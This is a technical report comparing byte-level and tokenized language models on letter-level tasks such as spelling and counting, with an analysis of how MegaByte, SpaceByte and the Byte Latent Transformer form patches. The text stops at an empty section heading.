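# Do patches in byte-level language models bring back the spelling and counting failures of tokenization?

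## Tokens, bytes and patches: the background

A byte-level language model reads and writes text as raw bytes, the 256 values in which computers store it. Most language models instead use a tokenizer, a program that replaces short strings of characters with numbers, and receive only the numbers. These models have often failed at questions about single letters, such as how many times r occurs in "strawberry". A byte-level model should do better, because it receives every unaccented English letter as a separate byte. But running a large model on every byte takes a lot of computation, so most designs group consecutive bytes into patches and run their largest component once per patch. Patches resemble tokens, which raises the question of whether they also obscure individual letters, this time inside the model.

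### How a tokenizer hides letters

Most tokenizers today work with subword tokens, strings from a fixed vocabulary that range from a single character to a whole word. A common way to build the vocabulary is byte-pair encoding, which Sato and Sasano (2026) explain in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?* The procedure starts with single characters, joins the neighbouring pair that occurs most often in a large body of text into a new unit, and repeats. This yields a ranked list of merge rules. To tokenize new text, the program splits it into characters and applies the rules in order of rank. In one of their examples, "abcd" at the start of a word becomes "a" and "bcd" if the rule joining b and c outranks the rule joining c and d, and "ab" and "cd" if the ranks are reversed.

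The tokenizer then replaces each token with a number, its position in the vocabulary, which the model uses to look up the token's embedding, a list of numbers. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) shows that GPT-4's tokenizer splits "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry". The model therefore receives three numbers, and the number for "berry" doesn't indicate that the token contains two r's. To count the r's in "strawberry", the model must have learned elsewhere that "str" contains one, "aw" none and "berry" two. It has to learn such facts about many other tokens too, because a capital letter, a leading space or a bracket can change the split. The variants of "strawberry" listed in the paper involve 22 distinct tokens. In this report, a blind spot is a systematic failure on letters that arises because the model processes a group of characters as one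 unit.

Subword models still learn a fair amount of spelling. Researchers measure this with a probe, a small classifier trained to read one property off a model's internal vectors. Itzhak and Levy (2021), in *Models In a Spelling Bee*, trained a probe to spell out a token from its embedding alone, and it recovered a surprising amount of the spelling of tokens it hadn't seen in training. Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters and how do they know it?*, used a simpler test, whether a token contains a given letter, and reported a score of 93.7 out of 100 for the model GPT-J, which is probably too high. According to Sato and Sasano, the study's headline results hold only for the letter z, and a probe can do well just by estimating length, because longer tokens are more likely to contain any given letter. When they matched tokens for length and included all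 letters, their probe reached 84.0% on GPT-J, where guessing gives 50%.

Sato and Sasano trained small models on altered text to find out how models learn about spelling without seeing the letters. A 12-layer model trained on ordinary web text scored 66.7% on their probe. When they replaced every token with a fixed random string, which keeps the grammar intact but removes the link between spelling and meaning, the score fell to 53.8%. Words that look alike often mean similar things ("slip", "slide", "slope"), and endings such as "-ed" go with a grammatical role, so the contexts in which a token appears carry some information about its letters.

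English spelling patterns also help. With a tokenizer that cuts words into blocks of three letters, the probe stayed at chance for blocks at the start of a word (50.1%) but reached 80.3% for later blocks, where the preceding block limits what can follow. The merge rules also reveal a little about spelling. On text with randomly replaced letters, the probe scored 58.2% with byte-pair encoding, against 50.0% when whole words served as tokens. These results are for a small model on English text, and Sato and Sasano acknowledge that word lists and spelling rules in the training data may also contribute.

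A model can encode a word's letters and still fail to answer questions about them. Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, found that Llama 3 8B spelled out 94.41% of single tokens correctly, although the embeddings held little information about letters beyond the first; later layers reconstructed the rest. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, tested open models on counting, using a balanced set of words in which a letter occurred one, two or three times. The models scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. Yet probes recovered the correct count from most layers with over 80% accuracy, and in the two models examined most closely, the last layers lowered the correct answer's probability. These models had 2 to 9 billion parameters and had to answer at once, without spelling the word out first, so the result is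 weak evidence about the largest systems. But as late as January 2026, Hou, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *SubTokenTest*, still described letter counting as a weakness of language models and traced it to tokenization.

### What reading bytes costs

Feeding bytes directly to the model removes the tokenizer and its vocabulary. In *ByT5*, Xue, Barua and colleagues (2021) built a byte-level counterpart to the subword model mT5. ByT5 needs embeddings only for the 256 byte values and a few special symbols, while a subword model stores tens or hundreds of thousands. But a byte-level model has roughly four times as many positions to process for the same text. Xue and colleagues measured an average of 4.1 bytes per token across their multilingual training text, with a range from 2.5 in Maltese to 9.0 in Khmer. *Byte Language Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives an average of 4.56 for its training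 text.

A transformer, the standard architecture for language models, alternates two kinds of layer. An attention layer lets each position draw information from other positions, in most language models only earlier ones. A feed-forward layer transforms the vector at each position separately, so four times as many positions require four times as much feed-forward computation. Full attention compares positions pair by pair, so its computation grows with the square of the length and increases about sixteenfold when there are four times as many positions.

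*Byte Latent Transformer* (Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues, 2024) points out that more efficient attention mainly helps small models, because in large ones the feed-forward layers account for most of the computation and run on every byte. Generation is also slower, since the model has to produce its output one byte at a time. *MrT5* (2024) puts ByT5 at up to ten times slower than mT5 when generating, depending on the length of the input.

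A flat byte model, in which every layer runs on every byte, accepts the bill. Patches are the usual way to avoid it.

### The hierarchical design

A hierarchical model works on bytes at its input and output and on patches, or words, in between. Suppose it treats "strawberry" as one patch. A small component, the local encoder, reads the ten bytes and condenses them into a patch vector, a single list of numbers. The global model, by far the largest component, then runs once on that vector and uses attention to draw on the vectors of earlier patches. Some authors call this component the latent transformer or the trunk. Another small component, the local decoder, uses the global model's output to predict the next bytes one at a time. The global model runs once for the whole word, while a flat byte model of the same size would run ten times, so the average patch length largely determines how much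 compute the whole system needs.

*Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling* (Edman and Fraser, 2026) describes two leading designs, the Byte Latent Transformer and Bolmo, as having one byte-level layer, then 16 to 32 layers over patches, then 4 to 9 byte-level layers for the output. Most of the computation happens in the patch layers, where no position stands for a single letter.

However, patch vectors and token embeddings are produced differently. A token embedding is looked up in a table, and it contains information about the token's spelling only if training puts it there. The local encoder computes a patch vector from the bytes themselves, so the spelling can affect the vector directly, and "strawberry" and "Strawberry" share nine of their ten input bytes. In the Byte Latent Transformer, the local decoder receives byte-level vectors directly from the local encoder as well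 as the global model's output, so information about the letters can also reach it without passing through the global model.

Designs differ most in where they put the patch boundaries. MegaByte starts a new patch after a fixed number of bytes, which is simple but can split the same word differently each time it appears. Other models start a new patch after spaces and similar characters, so that patches roughly match words. This works well for English but poorly for languages that do not put spaces between words, and the average patch length cannot be adjusted. The Byte Latent Transformer uses entropy patching, which starts a new patch wherever the next byte is hard for a small separate model to predict, typically at the first letter of a word. H-Net and Bolmo use a trained boundary predictor.

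During generation, any such rule has to work without looking ahead, since the later bytes do not exist yet. Pagnoni and colleagues say the rule must divide the beginning of a text the same way whatever follows it. Byte-pair encoding fails this condition because the same opening letters can be split into different tokens depending on how the word continues.

### Three questions in one

The question of whether patches bring back the failures of tokenization combines separate claims that need different evidence, and a design could do well on one and badly on another.

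The natural way to test whether patch vectors retain character information is with a probe. One would train a classifier to identify the letter at each position in a patch from the patch's vector, then test it on patches it wasn't trained on, so that it cannot succeed by memorizing. Hiraoka and Inui did this for tokens, with a separate 26-way classifier for each of the first five letters. High accuracy would show that the vectors retain the letters tested, but low accuracy might just mean that the probe is too weak. A linear classifier could not extract letters from Hiraoka and Inui's embeddings at all, so they had to use a more flexible one.

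The counting study by Datta and colleagues gives reason not to assume that a global model uses information about letters just because it retains it. Correct answers do not prove use either. If letters can pass straight from the local encoder to the local decoder, a hierarchical model may spell a word perfectly while its global model contributes nothing to the spelling. Interventions provide stronger evidence. Datta and colleagues, for instance, copied internal vectors from a run on one word into a run on another and measured how far the answer shifted. One can also train several models on the same data, vary only which layers run on bytes and which on patches, and compare their results on letter tasks.

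Testing whether errors concentrate at patch boundaries requires error rates sorted by a byte's position within its patch. These rates are hard to interpret because boundaries often fall where the text is hard to predict anyway, and entropy patching puts them there on purpose. Wang and colleagues found that large prediction errors cluster near the edges of word-like pieces of text even in a flat byte model, which has no patches. A peak in errors at the boundaries of a hierarchical model is therefore weak evidence that patches cause the errors until someone compares it with a flat model on the same bytes, or moves the boundaries without changing the text.

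### CUTE, the usual test

Much of the published evidence is less detailed than this and consists of a score on CUTE (Character-level Understanding of Tokens Evaluation). Edman, Schmid and Fraser (2024) designed CUTE for subword models, and it has 14 tasks. Most come in pairs, one on the letters of a word and one on the words of a sentence, so that a researcher can tell a model that misunderstands the instruction from one that cannot handle letters. The examples below follow the list in *StochasTok* (2025), with the word containment and similarity tasks given in general form.

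| Task | Letters | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling | Spell out the word "there": *t h e r e* | – |
| Inverse spelling | Write the word spelled out as "t h e r e": *there* | – |
| Containment | Is there a "c" in "there"?: *no* | Is a given word in a given sentence? |
| Insertion | Add "b" after every "e" in "there": *thebreb* | Add "is" after every "the" in "the sky is blue": *the is sky is blue* |
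| Deletion | Delete every "e" in "there": *thr* | Delete every "the" in "the sky is blue": *sky is blue* |
| Substitution | Replace every "e" with "a" in "there": *thara* | Replace every "the" with "is" in "the sky is blue": *is sky is blue* |
| Swapping | Swap "t" and "r" in "there": *rhete* | Swap "the" and "is" in "the sky is blue": *is sky the blue* |
| Similarity | Which of two words is closer in spelling to a third? | Which of two words is closer in meaning to a third? |

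Each prompt contains an instruction, four worked examples and the question. The spelling prompt spells out "alphabet", "hello", "zebra" and "tongue" before it asks for "cow". The letter manipulation tasks draw on the 1,000 most frequent English words of at least three letters that suit the task, and the word versions use short sentences from simple stories. The evaluation script strips away extra text around the answer and requires the rest to match the reference answer character for character, so a model that writes "H-E-L-L-O" where the examples have spaces gets no credit. Guessing earns 50% on containment and similarity and practically nothing elsewhere, so a score of 55% is barely better than chance on letter containment but respectable on letter insertion.

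The results for subword models were good evidence that tokens cause the trouble. Models spelled well and could edit the words in a sentence, but they did much worse at the same edits on letters. For insertion, the gap reached 72.8 points in Command-R+. Edman and colleagues then repeated the letter tasks with random strings of consonants, which tokenizers break into much smaller pieces (1.6 characters per token on average, against 5.4 for the ordinary words). The models did as well or better on these strings in every task except inverse spelling, where they sometimes added vowels and turned "c q n r w" into "conquer".

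A low CUTE score from a hierarchical model does not by itself show that patches are at fault. Edman and Fraser trained a 12-layer flat byte model and then continued its training in two ways. It scored 94.0 after training on CUTE-style examples alone, and 31.2 after training on a mixture of 1% such examples and 99% ordinary text. The model has no patches, so patching cannot explain the gap of more than 60 points, but the difference in training data can. A hierarchical model that scores 31 might do so for the same reason. Attributing its low score to patches requires a flat model with the same training that scores higher.

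Comparing scores across papers also requires care. Wang and colleagues rescale containment scores so that guessing scores zero, and they add random-string versions, for a total of 19 tasks. Edman and Fraser leave out the two similarity tasks.

CUTE, the most common test, has no letter-counting task, so it covers only the spelling half of this report's question. A model that can spell and edit words can't be assumed to count their letters, because one letter skill can improve without another. When Rabe and colleagues added each token's spelling to its embedding in a small subword model, accuracy at counting letters rose from 12.6% to 27.4%, but accuracy at writing a word backwards stayed at 0%.

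## MegaByte: patches of a fixed number of bytes

MegaByte is an early hierarchical model that starts a new patch after a fixed number of bytes. Yu, Simig and colleagues (2023) presented it in *MEGABYTE* as a way to model very long sequences, including image and audio files, and used patches of eight bytes for text. The model builds each patch vector by placing byte embeddings end to end. MegaByte is a good first case because both rules are so simple that we can check the claim that patches hide letters against the design itself.

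### From bytes to patches and back

The paper's illustration uses patches of four bytes, so "megabyte" becomes "mega" and "byte". MegaByte looks up an embedding for each byte and adds a vector that encodes the byte's position in the text. It then joins the four results into one patch vector. If a byte's embedding has D numbers, the patch vector has 4D. The first D come from "m", the next D from "e", and so on. The main text model uses patches of eight bytes and patch vectors of 2,048 numbers, so each byte accounts for 256.

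The global model must not receive the patch it is helping to predict, because its output could then contain the answer. MegaByte prevents this by shifting the patches one position later. The global model receives a learned placeholder at the first position, "mega" at the second and "byte" at the third, and it attends only to the current and earlier positions. The output at the second position, which helps to predict "byte", therefore depends only on the placeholder and "mega".

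This output is as long as a patch vector. MegaByte cuts it into four parts, one for each byte of the next patch, and passes each part through the same matrix to match the local decoder's width. To generate "byte", the local decoder combines the first part with another learned placeholder and predicts "b". It then combines the second part with the embedding of "b" and predicts "y", and so on until the patch is complete. The finished patch goes into the global model, and the process repeats for the following patch.

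The global model doesn't choose the whole patch at once because there are 256⁴ possible patches of four bytes, over four billion, which is too many to choose from directly. It could predict each byte separately, but that would produce nonsense. If the text could continue with "cat" or "dog" with equal probability, separate predictions for each position would also give some probability to "cag" and "dot". A local decoder that has already produced "c" and "a" can rule out "g".

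Running a transformer takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter at each position. With patches of P bytes, MegaByte therefore needs about 2(G/P + L) operations per byte, where G is the number of parameters in the global model and L the number in the local decoder. In the main text model, G is 758 million and L is 262 million, so each byte takes about as much computation as in a flat model with 357 million parameters, although MegaByte has more than a billion. The local decoder does almost three quarters of this computation. Its 18 layers run on every byte, but their input includes little text beyond the current patch.

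### Letters inside the patch vector

MegaByte preserves the characters when it forms a patch vector. It concatenates the embeddings of the patch's bytes, an operation Yu and colleagues describe as lossless. Each byte has its own block of dimensions, which no other byte affects. As long as the 256 byte values have distinct embeddings, one can recover the letters of a patch in order from its vector. The embedding of a subword token is not divided into blocks for individual bytes.

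A patch vector can also hold far more information than the bytes in its patch. Four bytes carry at most 32 bits of information, while a vector of 1,024 16-bit numbers can hold 16,384 bits, 512 times as much. The ratio is the same for eight bytes and a vector of 2,048 such numbers.

This arithmetic shows that a single vector has room for several letters, but not that the vector stores them. A token embedding of the same size has just as much room, and subword models still make spelling mistakes. Whether later layers can use the stored letters depends on how the vector encodes them and on what training rewards.

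The letters are easy to read out of MegaByte's patches, at least at the input. With 256 numbers per byte, even a linear classifier should be able to tell them apart. Nothing guarantees that this remains true in later layers, because every layer of the global model can mix the blocks and training rewards only better predictions of the next bytes. If the model already represents which word a patch belongs to, and the exact letters no longer improve its predictions, it can overwrite them. Yu and colleagues did not probe the global model's inner layers, so it is unknown how many layers keep the letters readable.

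### One word, four alignments

Fixed patches cause a different problem, which affects words more than letters. With four-byte patches, how the model splits "patching" depends on how many bytes come before it. If the word starts at a patch boundary, it becomes "patc" and "hing". One extra byte anywhere earlier in the text, such as a second space in the first line, changes the split. In the table below, underscores stand for bytes of the neighbouring text.

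| Bytes between the last boundary and the word | Resulting patches |
|---|---|
| 0 | patc, hing |
| 1 | \_pat, chin, g\_\_\_ |
| 2 | \_\_pa, tchi, ng\_\_ |
| 3 | \_\_\_p, atch, ing\_ |

No patch appears in more than one row. The global model's first layer multiplies "p" in the first block of a patch vector and "p" in the second by different weights, so they are different inputs to the model. Weights that respond to "patc" followed by "hing" won't automatically respond to any of the other rows. The model has to learn separately for each of the four alignments that the patches spell the same word, with only about a quarter of the examples for each. It also has to ignore neighbouring bytes, such as the three bytes of following text in "g\_\_\_". With MegaByte's usual eight-byte patches, there are eight alignments.

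Alignment also complicates questions about letters, even though every row contains every letter. Depending on the row, the third letter of "patching" is in the third or fourth block of the first patch, or in the first or second block of the second patch. To count letters in the word, a model must add up counts from two or three patches.

Yu and colleagues recognised that the model might have to relearn a word at each offset within a patch, and tried to reduce this problem with convolutional layers. These compute a new vector for each byte from that byte and a few before it, using the same weights everywhere in the text. The vector for the "t" in "patching" then includes information about the preceding "pa", even when a patch boundary separates them. On scientific papers, the model scored 0.6871 bits per byte both with and without the convolutions, and the gains on audio and images were tiny.

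Alignment may still matter. The convolutions remove only part of the problem, since the vector for "t" still ends up in a different block at each offset. They also use computation, so Yu and colleagues gave this version one fewer global layer to keep the total constant.

### Errors within a patch

MegaByte's predictions get worse towards the end of each patch. Yu and colleagues plot this decline without listing the values, and attribute it to the local decoder, the weaker of the two components. When MegaByte predicts the first byte of a patch, the latest patch vector covers the text up to the preceding byte. By the eighth byte, seven more bytes have appeared, and only the local decoder has processed them. The number of preceding bytes that the latest patch vector doesn't cover is called the patch lag, and here it grows from zero to seven within every patch.

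MegaByte places patch boundaries at fixed intervals regardless of the text, unlike entropy patching. Over a long document, easy and difficult bytes are about equally likely to land at any position in a patch, so the rise in errors almost certainly comes from the architecture.

The first remedy, strided inference, runs the model twice over the same text, with the patch boundaries shifted by half a patch in the second run. It keeps only the predictions for the first half of each patch, so the two runs together cover every byte. On PG-19, a collection of English books published before 1919, this lowered the error from 0.9079 to 0.8926 bits per byte, with twice the computation. A sliding window, which also doubles the computation but uses it to give each byte more preceding text, lowered the error to 0.8918. Combining the two methods lowered it to 0.8751, with four times the computation.

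The figures for strided inference allow a rough estimate of how much a byte's position in its patch affects prediction. If bytes in the first half of a patch have an average loss of 0.8926 bits, and all bytes together average 0.9079, then bytes in the second half must average about 0.923, a modest increase of some 3% over the first half.

The second remedy, cross-patch attention, gives the local decoder access to the last few bytes of the preceding patch. When Yu and colleagues removed it and used the saved computation for extra layers, the error on scientific papers fell slightly, from 0.6871 to 0.6781 bits per byte. On images, removing it raised the error from 3.158 to 3.259.

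The text result suggests that the global model passes on at least the spelling needed to finish a word. Suppose a boundary divides "patching" into "patc" and "hing". Without cross-patch attention, the local decoder has no direct access to the letters in "patc" when it predicts "h", so any information it has about them must come through the global model. If the global model lost the spelling of its patches, the local decoder would often fail to continue a word across a boundary, and overall error should rise sharply, but it did not.

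However, this evidence is indirect and covers only the most recent letters. Yu and colleagues did not report errors by position for the version without cross-patch attention. Finishing a word also rarely requires knowing the third letter of another word two sentences earlier, which is the kind of detail a model needs to answer a spelling question.

### SpaceByte: boundaries after spaces

In *SpaceByte*, Slagle (2024) objected that fixed patches put computation in the wrong place. The first letter of a word is usually much harder to predict than the rest, so a large global model should help most there. A boundary after every eighth byte usually falls inside a word, where a small local component could often predict the next byte alone.

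SpaceByte therefore runs its global layers after each "spacelike" byte, unless the byte before it was also spacelike. A byte is spacelike if it is not a letter, a digit or a continuation byte (the second or a later byte of a multi-byte character), so spaces, punctuation marks and line breaks all qualify. This splits "The enemy came" into "The ", "enemy " and "came", with each space at the end of its patch. "Patching" followed by a space forms the same patch wherever it occurs in a sentence, which removes most of the alignment problem.

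The change weakens the argument about lossless patch vectors, because SpaceByte does not concatenate embeddings. Its first byte-level layers process the text, and the global layers then take the vector at the spacelike byte, padded with zeros to reach the greater width. This vector has no separate block for each letter of the word. It contains information about the letters only to the extent that attention in the byte-level layers has copied it there. However, the byte-level layers after the global ones still have a separate vector for every letter, and their attention window is much longer than that of MegaByte's local decoder, so they have better access to the letters.

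Slagle trained each design with the same amount of computation (10¹⁹ operations) and tuned its size and depth. The table gives each design's lowest error in bits per byte.

| Model | Books | Scientific papers | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subword model (tokenizer fitted to each dataset) | 0.989 | 0.768 | 0.508 |
| Flat byte model | 1.138 | 0.909 | 0.655 |
| Flat byte model, sliding attention window | 1.089 | 0.818 | 0.560 |
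| MegaByte | 1.083 | 0.822 | 0.570 |
| SpaceByte with fixed patches | 1.112 | 0.804 | 0.552 |
| SpaceByte | 1.009 | 0.748 | 0.500 |

The last two rows are the most informative because they share an architecture and have roughly the same average patch length. Moving the boundaries to the ends of words lowered the error by 7% to 9%. Word boundaries give the global layers consistent units, and they also place the computation just before the hardest letter to predict. Slagle attributes the improvement to the second effect, but this comparison can't separate the two.

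Yu and colleagues found that MegaByte clearly beat a flat byte model trained with the same computation, with 1.000 against 1.057 bits per byte on PG-19. But their flat model had a context of only 1,024 bytes, compared with MegaByte's 8,192. The table shows that when Slagle used a sliding window to give the flat model a longer context, MegaByte's lead shrank to almost nothing on books and vanished on papers and code.

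Slagle concluded that SpaceByte roughly matches subword models. In experiments on models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, Pagnoni and colleagues found that an approximation of SpaceByte improved on MegaByte but remained far behind a model with Llama 3's tokenizer. Subword models also did better in Slagle's preliminary tests on Chinese, which does not put spaces between words. Fixed patches remain useful as a baseline. *Scratchpad Patching* (2026), for example, tests patches of 2, 4, 8 and 16 bytes.

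### The missing letter test

In these experiments, Yu and colleagues and Slagle measured only how well their models predict text, images or audio. A model could lower its bits per byte by 9% without getting better at reversing a word. No spelling, counting or other character test of MegaByte itself has been found.

Maliyawala and Lisal (2026), in *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data*, come closest to filling the gap. They trained a model with four-byte patches and a subword model on the same 10 billion bytes in the same order. Both models have roughly 350 million parameters and a main component of 26 layers. The character test has 600 questions from twelve tasks, including naming the first, last or nth letter of a word, counting, reversing and sorting. With five worked examples in the prompt, the patch model answered 20.8% correctly and the subword model 17.8%, a difference that could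 easily be due to chance. After further training on the same 200 examples per task, the patch model reached 53.7% and the subword model 40.0%, a difference too large to be explained by chance in the choice of questions.

The patch model had this lead even though it was worse than the subword model at predicting ordinary text (0.963 bits per byte against 0.916) and at recalling facts. Four-byte patches evidently did not prevent it from learning letter tasks, and it learned more from the same examples than the subword model did.

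It is harder to say what their results imply for MegaByte, which Maliyawala and Lisal say they did not reimplement. Their encoder processes each byte together with a marker for its place in the patch and then averages the four results, so the letters don't keep separate blocks. Their local decoder can also look back 64 bytes across patch boundaries, which often covers the word in question, so the letters may have reached the answer without passing through the global model. They also trained each model only once and had no flat byte model for measuring how much the patches hurt performance.

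## The Byte Latent Transformer: what each component can see

The Byte Latent Transformer (BLT), which Pagnoni and colleagues built in versions with 400 million to 8 billion parameters, changes both of MegaByte's rules. It sets patch boundaries by how predictable the text is, and it uses attention layers to condense each patch into a summary in which no letter has its own block. Information about individual letters can therefore be lost before it reaches the global model, BLT's largest component. But the local decoder also has direct access to recent bytes, so the full system may handle letters even when the global model lacks that information.

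### Boundaries where the next byte is uncertain

BLT relies on a separate small language model to place the boundaries. This entropy model has 100 million parameters, looks at up to 512 preceding bytes and gives each of the 256 possible next bytes a probability. The entropy of these probabilities measures how uncertain the model is about byte xᵢ:

H(xᵢ) = −Σᵥ p(xᵢ = v | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) · log p(xᵢ = v | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

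The sum runs over all 256 values v. With logarithms to base 2, the entropy is 0 bits if one byte has probability 1, 1 bit if two bytes each have probability 1/2, and 8 bits if all 256 are equally likely. The formula uses only the text before byte i, so BLT can apply it while generating.

Pagnoni and colleagues tested two rules. The first starts a new patch at every byte where the entropy H(xᵢ) exceeds a global threshold θ. The second starts one where the rise in entropy from the previous byte, H(xᵢ) − H(xᵢ₋₁), exceeds a threshold. Entropy tends to fall over the course of a word, because each letter narrows down what can follow, so a clear rise usually marks the start of something new. With either rule, a higher threshold produces longer patches, and the threshold can be set to give any average length.

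Models using the two rules predict text equally well in bits per byte. In the 2025 conference version of their paper, Pagnoni and colleagues also compare the rules in 8B models on seven benchmarks. The model using the rule based on rises averaged 61.1, the one using the global threshold 59.7, and a subword model 60.0. Almost two thirds of the gap between the two rules comes from a single programming test, so the gap is weak evidence of which rule is better in general.

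The paper illustrates the global threshold with a sentence about *Game of Thrones* that ends in "a fantasy epic by George R.R. Martin." The entropy exceeds the threshold at "G" and again at "e", then stays low until the end of the name, because even a small model can predict the rest after "Ge" in this context. "G" therefore becomes a one-byte patch, and the remaining 17 bytes, "eorge R.R. Martin", form a single patch.

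The global model thus receives one vector for 17 characters, while Llama 3 tokens average 4.4 bytes. This saves computation when the aim is to continue the text. But letters that are easy to predict are not necessarily easy to count or rearrange. The entropy model creates the longest patches where the text is most predictable, even if someone later asks how many r's the name contains.

Later versions limit this effect. *Fast Byte Latent Transformer* (Kallini, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2026) caps patches at eight bytes, which would split "eorge R.R. Martin" into at least three patches.

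### From bytes to a patch vector

In the 8B model, the final "n" of "Martin" starts as an embedding of 1,280 numbers. To add information about the bytes just before it, BLT takes the six strings of three to eight bytes that end at this "n", known as n-grams: "tin", "rtin", "artin", "Martin", and "Martin" with the one or two bytes before it. There are far too many possible strings to give each its own embedding, so a hash function, a fixed formula that turns a string into a number, assigns each string to a row in a table of 500,000 embeddings. BLT adds the six embeddings from this table to that of "n" and divides the sum by seven.

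Looking up strings in a table resembles what a subword model does with tokens. Unrelated strings can share a row in the table. But the sum still includes the embedding of "n" itself, so the model doesn't have to learn separately that each string ends in "n".

Each byte's vector next passes through the local encoder, a single transformer layer. Each byte can attend to a window of 512 bytes, including bytes in earlier patches, and the layer takes their positions into account. No information about the letters has to be lost up to this point, because every byte still has its own vector.

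BLT then condenses the 17 vectors of "eorge R.R. Martin" into one. It first makes an initial summary by max-pooling, which keeps the largest of the 17 values in each dimension. This summary is the query in a cross-attention layer, where one set of vectors draws information from another. The layer uses the query to weight each byte in the patch, then adds a weighted average of the bytes' contents to the summary. Several attention heads do this in parallel with different weights, all using only information from within the patch.

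This step could lose both the order and the number of letters. Max-pooling does not record which byte supplied each value, and the cross-attention has no position markers, so shuffling the 17 vectors would not change the result. If the inputs were plain byte embeddings, "was" and "saw" would produce identical patch vectors. So would "r" and "rr", because the maximum and the weighted average of identical vectors do not depend on how many there are.

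BLT avoids these extreme cases because its byte vectors already contain some context when it pools them. For example, the vector for the "s" at the end of "was" includes information about the n-gram "was", and the vector for the "w" at the end of "saw" includes information about "saw". Pooling preserves order and repetition only through this context. In the 2025 version of the paper, the cross-attention uses the byte vectors after the encoder layer has processed them. The formulas in the 2024 version use the layer's input instead, so information about order within a patch would come only from n-grams.

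BLT can also lose information about a letter's identity if the attention heads give the letter little weight and larger values mask it during max-pooling. A patch vector is large enough to encode every letter in the patch, as the arithmetic for MegaByte showed, but BLT has to learn to encode them.

### What the global model needs

The global model of the 8B version has 32 layers and 6.4 billion parameters. As in MegaByte, each layer can overwrite information about letters that doesn't help predict the next bytes.

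One experiment suggests that the global model can operate largely on units that resemble tokens. Pagnoni and colleagues started the global model from the weights of Llama 3.1, a subword model, and then trained the whole system, changing these weights more slowly than those of the local models. The resulting model scored 63.7 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, compared with 25.2 for a BLT trained from scratch on the same amount of data and 66.3 for Llama 3.1 itself. Most of what the subword model had learned thus remained useful when patch vectors replaced its token embeddings. The global model had acquired most of its knowledge before it received any vectors computed from letters, although this doesn't show that it ignores letters.

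### Two routes from input letters to output

The local decoder starts with the local encoder's vector for each byte. In each layer, every byte first attends to the global output through cross-attention and then to earlier bytes through ordinary attention. In both the encoder and the decoder, attention to earlier bytes can cross patch boundaries.

Kallini and colleagues specify which global output each byte may use. The last byte of a patch uses the output for its own patch, which is now complete, and every other byte uses the output for the previous patch. When BLT generates "eorge R.R. Martin", it therefore predicts "e" and all 16 bytes after it with the output it computed at "G". The patch lag reaches 16 bytes at the final "n". Each byte can use only one global output, so that vector must contain any information the decoder gets from the global model about earlier patches.

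Suppose a user asks BLT to spell "strawberry". The letters can reach the answer in two ways:

- **Through the patch vectors.** The global model's output tells the decoder which letters to write. This route works over long distances, but only if the letters survive pooling and the layers of the global model.
- **Around the global model.** The letters remain separate in the byte-level vectors, and the decoder looks back at them directly. The patch boundaries make no difference to this route, but the decoder's window limits it to recent text.

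The window is 512 bytes, enough to cover the word in a short question. Information can also travel further, because each layer can pick up what the previous layer gathered. With one encoder layer and six decoder layers, it can in theory travel up to about 3,600 bytes in the 8B model. Kallini and colleagues describe a slightly different decoder, which starts from plain byte embeddings instead of the encoder's vectors. This decoder has the same bypass, because the letters still reach it without passing through a patch vector.

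### What the bypass could do alone

No published experiment appears to have separated the effects of these two routes in BLT, so the roles described here are inferred from the architecture.

Copying letters should be possible through the bypass alone. To spell "cow" as "c o w", the decoder has to find the letter it wrote last, look up the next letter in the original word and write it after a space. Attention is well suited to this kind of lookup. Repeated letters, as in "hello", make the task harder because the decoder has to keep track of its place, but it still needs only the bytes in its window.

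The decoder also has to detect that the user wants a word spelled out. The global model can help with this even if it has no information about letters, because its output only has to convey something like "spell the last word", and the decoder can take the letters from the bytes.

Edits require more computation than copying. To replace every "e" in "there" with "a", the decoder must copy the word and check each letter against the instruction. Swapping two letters involves two replacements at once. To count the r's in "strawberry", the decoder has to find them, add them up and turn the total into a digit. The decoder's six layers may be enough for any of these tasks, but the additional steps have to fit into the same small network. The global model can take over this work only if its patch vectors contain the letters in a form it can use.

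BLT scores almost perfectly on spelling in CUTE but much lower on most letter edits, which fits this account. Edman and Fraser found in controlled experiments that attention between bytes contributes most to a model's ability to manipulate letters, which also fits. Neither finding proves the account, because both could also hold if some letter information passes through the global model.

Kallini and colleagues provide indirect evidence of how well the local decoder can predict bytes without a new patch vector. To speed up generation, they let it write past the patch boundary using the last available global output. The full model then checks the draft and accepts it up to the first byte that differs from its own prediction. With drafts of eight bytes, a model with 1.28 billion global parameters accepted 91.1% of the bytes when translating French into English and 96.5% on a programming test.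 With drafts of 16 bytes, these rates fell to 76.9% and 88.9%.

The decoder can thus continue for several bytes with an outdated vector, but not only because of the bypass. The last global output may already contain a forecast of the next few words. In a larger version, with 2.82 billion global parameters and the local decoder kept at the same size, acceptance for the French translations was lower, at 87.2% for eight bytes and 69.9% for 16. One possible reason is that a stronger global model leads to more wording that the small decoder can't predict.

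### The local components barely grow

If letter edits depend mainly on the byte-level layers, the size of those layers matters more than the size of the whole model. Pagnoni and colleagues enlarged the byte-level layers far less than the global model.

| Version | Local encoder | Global model | Local decoder | Decoder layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400M | 7 million | 470 million | 50 million | 7 |
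| 1B | 12 million | 1 billion | 113 million | 9 |
| 4B | 12 million | 4.1 billion | 113 million | 9 |
| 8B | 20 million | 6.4 billion | 120 million | 6 |

From the smallest version to the largest, the global model grows almost fourteenfold, while the encoder and decoder together grow from 57 to 140 million parameters, mostly between the 400M and 1B versions. The 8B version's decoder is wider than the 1B version's but has three fewer layers, so it has fewer successive steps for working on letters.

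This is an efficient way to predict text. Assuming two operations per parameter and an average patch of 4.5 bytes, the local components account for about 9% of the computation per byte in the 8B version. In MegaByte, the local decoder alone accounted for almost three quarters of it. But a larger BLT will not necessarily be better at editing letters, since nearly all the additional capacity goes to the component that receives only patches.

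### What the ablations show

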